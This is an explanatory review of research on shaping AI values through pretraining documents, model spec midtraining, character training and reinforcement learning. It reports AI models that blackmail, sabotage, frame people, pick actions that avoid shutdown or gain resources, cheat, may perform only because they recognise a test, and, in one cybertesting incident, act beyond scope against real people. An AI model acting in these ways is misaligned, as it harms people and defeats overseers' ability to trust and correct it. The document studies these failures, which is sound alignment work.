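If the prior determines what examples leave open, one way to teach values is to change the prior. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data differed in what it included about AI. One was trained on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

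The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with a good action and a bad one that offered some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers kept the rest to test whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action when told they were AI assistants.

| Training data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
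|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues note that their good documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, a choice that a model trained on filtered data never reads about.

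All four models then went through the same supervised and preference training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one trained with documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. The timing of the documents mattered little. Without that prompt, the post-trained models chose the bad action 13.2% of the time if the documents had been present throughout base-model training, and 15.2% if they had appeared only in roughly the last 1% of it. Developers could therefore try the method on a base model they already have. The method lowered scores on general capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

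One result doesn't fit the idea that models come to behave like the AI described in their training data. After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Documents about well-behaved AI also didn't protect models from emergent misalignment.

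The test was close to the training data. On average, each covered question had more than 2,800 good documents about similar situations. Choosing between two written options is also easier than behaving well over a long task. The other scenarios were a fairer test, but they had the same format and concerned the same kinds of risk.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat the effect in a model similar to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on the same number of bad ones, and left a third copy unchanged. They then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering, with no safety training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In most of the chat tests, the copies trained on good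 and bad documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. The three copies' average scores on the agent tests did not differ significantly.

These results are hard to explain with a simple version of the character account, in which stories about treacherous machines should make a treacherous Assistant more likely. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make questions of AI conduct more salient to the model, which later training can then build on. The result applies to only one type of document, and documents that explain a model's own principles might work better.

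### Teaching Claude why

Kutasov and colleagues tried such documents at Anthropic after finding that Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in staged dilemmas. They attribute the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. They think that in an unfamiliar agent task, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. Their evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

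The most direct remedy, training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant facing very similar temptations and never giving in, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on transcripts in which the assistant reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%.

The likelihood ratio may explain the difference. An assistant that ignores an opportunity for blackmail may be honourable, or may not have noticed it. One that considers the opportunity and explains why blackmail would be wrong is much more likely to be honourable. There is also some support for the gradient account. Kutasov and colleagues report that the training worked better when they placed a prompt calling for ruthlessness before the good replies. Such a prompt makes good conduct less likely, so the model has more to learn, whereas inoculation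 prompting has the opposite effect.

In the most efficient dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on about 3 million tokens of this data reduced misconduct to about 1%, roughly the same as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test. The result depended on having Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice.

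The researchers also changed the prior itself by training the model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI. Some stories narrated the character's thoughts as it set a boundary or dealt with criticism. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The model still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself, which suggests it had not fully connected the documents with its own role.

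These are some of the best results for the hopeful argument, because the advice and stories were so unlike the test. However, they come from the company that makes the model, and a model could pass a staged dilemma either because its good character is sincere or because it recognises the test and puts on a performance. Good results on such a test can also be misleading. Direct training on similar cases brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods.

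### Model spec midtraining

Model spec midtraining, which Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced in 2026, also uses documents to affect what a model learns from later examples. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. In one experiment, the documents linked a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or America. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to like cream cheese and tested whether it would also adopt the value that the documents had given as the reason.

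Baines and colleagues repeated this with six models. To separate the effect of the documents on later learning from their direct effect, they calculated

T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T is the strength of the value after each kind of training. If a model scored 0.50 with neither, 0.60 with documents, 0.55 with fine-tuning and 0.80 with both, the result would be 0.15, the part that needs the combination. Across the six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and the other five could be due to chance. The models that responded to affordability were often not the ones that responded to America.

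The method did better against misconduct in agent tasks. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 67% of the time before the training. Fine-tuning on examples that followed the spec reduced this to 44%, or to 6% if the model had first read the documents. When 2% of the examples contradicted the spec, the rates were 65% without the documents and 31% with them. When 20% did, the rate returned to 67% even with the documents. The original paper reported more resistance to contradictory examples, but its curve began at about 50% misconduct, although another of its figures gave 5% for the same conditions. The documents therefore seem to make good examples more effective without reliably protecting the result from contradictory ones.

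### Values that fine-tuning teaches by accident

Fine-tuning can also set values that nobody meant to teach. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, repeatedly throughout post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers quickly. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on real conversations with ChatGPT raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on a synthetic dataset of everyday tasks raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The models largely picked up the stance of the data, since 72% of the relevant conversations in the first dataset were neutral and 67% of the relevant examples in the second were supportive.

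After that, preference training on two popular datasets usually changed little. The preferred and rejected replies in these datasets mostly differed in style, so they contained little evidence about values. Bhatia and colleagues then built 9,453 pairs of replies that took opposite sides. On these pairs, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred replies supported it, but moved the model only partway towards opposing it when they did not. PPO, an older method, hardly moved the model in either direction because it penalises departures from the starting model.

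This is good evidence that the contents of a dataset matter more than its purpose. It is weaker evidence about the prior, because the researchers did not trace these stances back to pretraining. We also can't infer from the stance on immigration a model expresses in its answers whether it would, for example, treat an immigrant's loan application fairly.

### Rewarding character directly

Character training tries to teach broad traits instead of rules for particular cases. Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, mixed a small amount of it into ordinary reinforcement learning. They rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness, humility about what the model knows and concern for people's welfare, in realistic conversations about subjects like law and engineering. Their model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and cheating, than a model that had the same amount of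 training without these conversations.

A model rewarded for good conduct only in conversations about health also did better on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, and the character account would predict it. Many of the 53 tests measure related things, so 44 improvements are weaker evidence than 44 independent successes would be.

The trained model was also harder to prompt into bad behaviour, though it still followed prompts asking for helpful behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine worsened much less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

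### Whether the values survive more reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning after the documents is a harder test, and the studies disagree.

| Study | Later reinforcement learning | Effect of the documents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Tasks that reward harmless conduct | Persisted, and conduct kept improving |
| OpenAI | Mathematics, code and question answering | Small on similar questions, absent on average in agent tests |
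| Baines and colleagues | Assignments where both motives agree | Weak without written reasoning, moderate with it |

The positive result comes from rewards that supported the values, so it shows that the two kinds of training work well together, but not that the values would survive rewards that favoured something else. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating. OpenAI's test used the kind of training that makes up much of modern post-training, but started from documents that were probably less effective.

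The assignment experiment shows how rewards can favour one motive over another even when both lead to the same action. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning. One possible cause is that finding the cheapest crew is easier than applying a charter with several steps. If a model tries both, its attempts based on price will be right more often and get more reward. Training could reinforce a shortcut over a sincere value in the same way, even if no example contradicts the value. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

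### How one generation affects the next

A model's behavior can also become part of its successor's training data, and Forethought describes two ways this happens. Developers train new models on answers and reasoning that older models wrote. According to the character account, this makes the new model more like the character that wrote them. The training data also includes what people write online about Claude or ChatGPT, from which new models may learn to predict that they themselves will behave as described.

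Removing the obvious examples of an attitude from the training data may not stop a model from learning it. Forethought cites experiments in which a model passed on an attitude even though researchers had filtered the data to remove it. The size of such effects probably depends on the training method, as it did for the animal preferences that Nief and colleagues studied. A more ordinary case is OpenAI's goblins, which appeared in the demonstrations for a later model.

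Forethought expects developers to be able to correct conspicuous habits with new data but to have more trouble with general attitudes. This fits with a catchphrase being easier to remove than a character is to change, though nobody has yet measured the difference across several generations of a commercial model. Users and companies also make change harder by building products around a model's existing behavior. Inheriting good values improves the next model's prior without extra effort, but if the inherited values include something like the performer's motive, developers could not detect it from the next model's good answers. Forethought recommends preparing alternative specs and training data in advance so that a developer can switch to them quickly.

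### How far low risk depends on good values

Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns a later model, Claude Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

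*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the institute later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Like the clerk that endorsed its charter but chose the cheapest crew, the model could state a value without acting on it.

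Anthropic argues that risk from misalignment is low for several reasons, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company bases the second claim partly on its training methods and alignment tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though they say its comments did not change their conclusions.

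Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Training may still have given Claude good values, but the evidence for those values was too weak to support the argument that the risk was low. That argument currently depends on the models' limited capabilities, which will provide less support as models improve.
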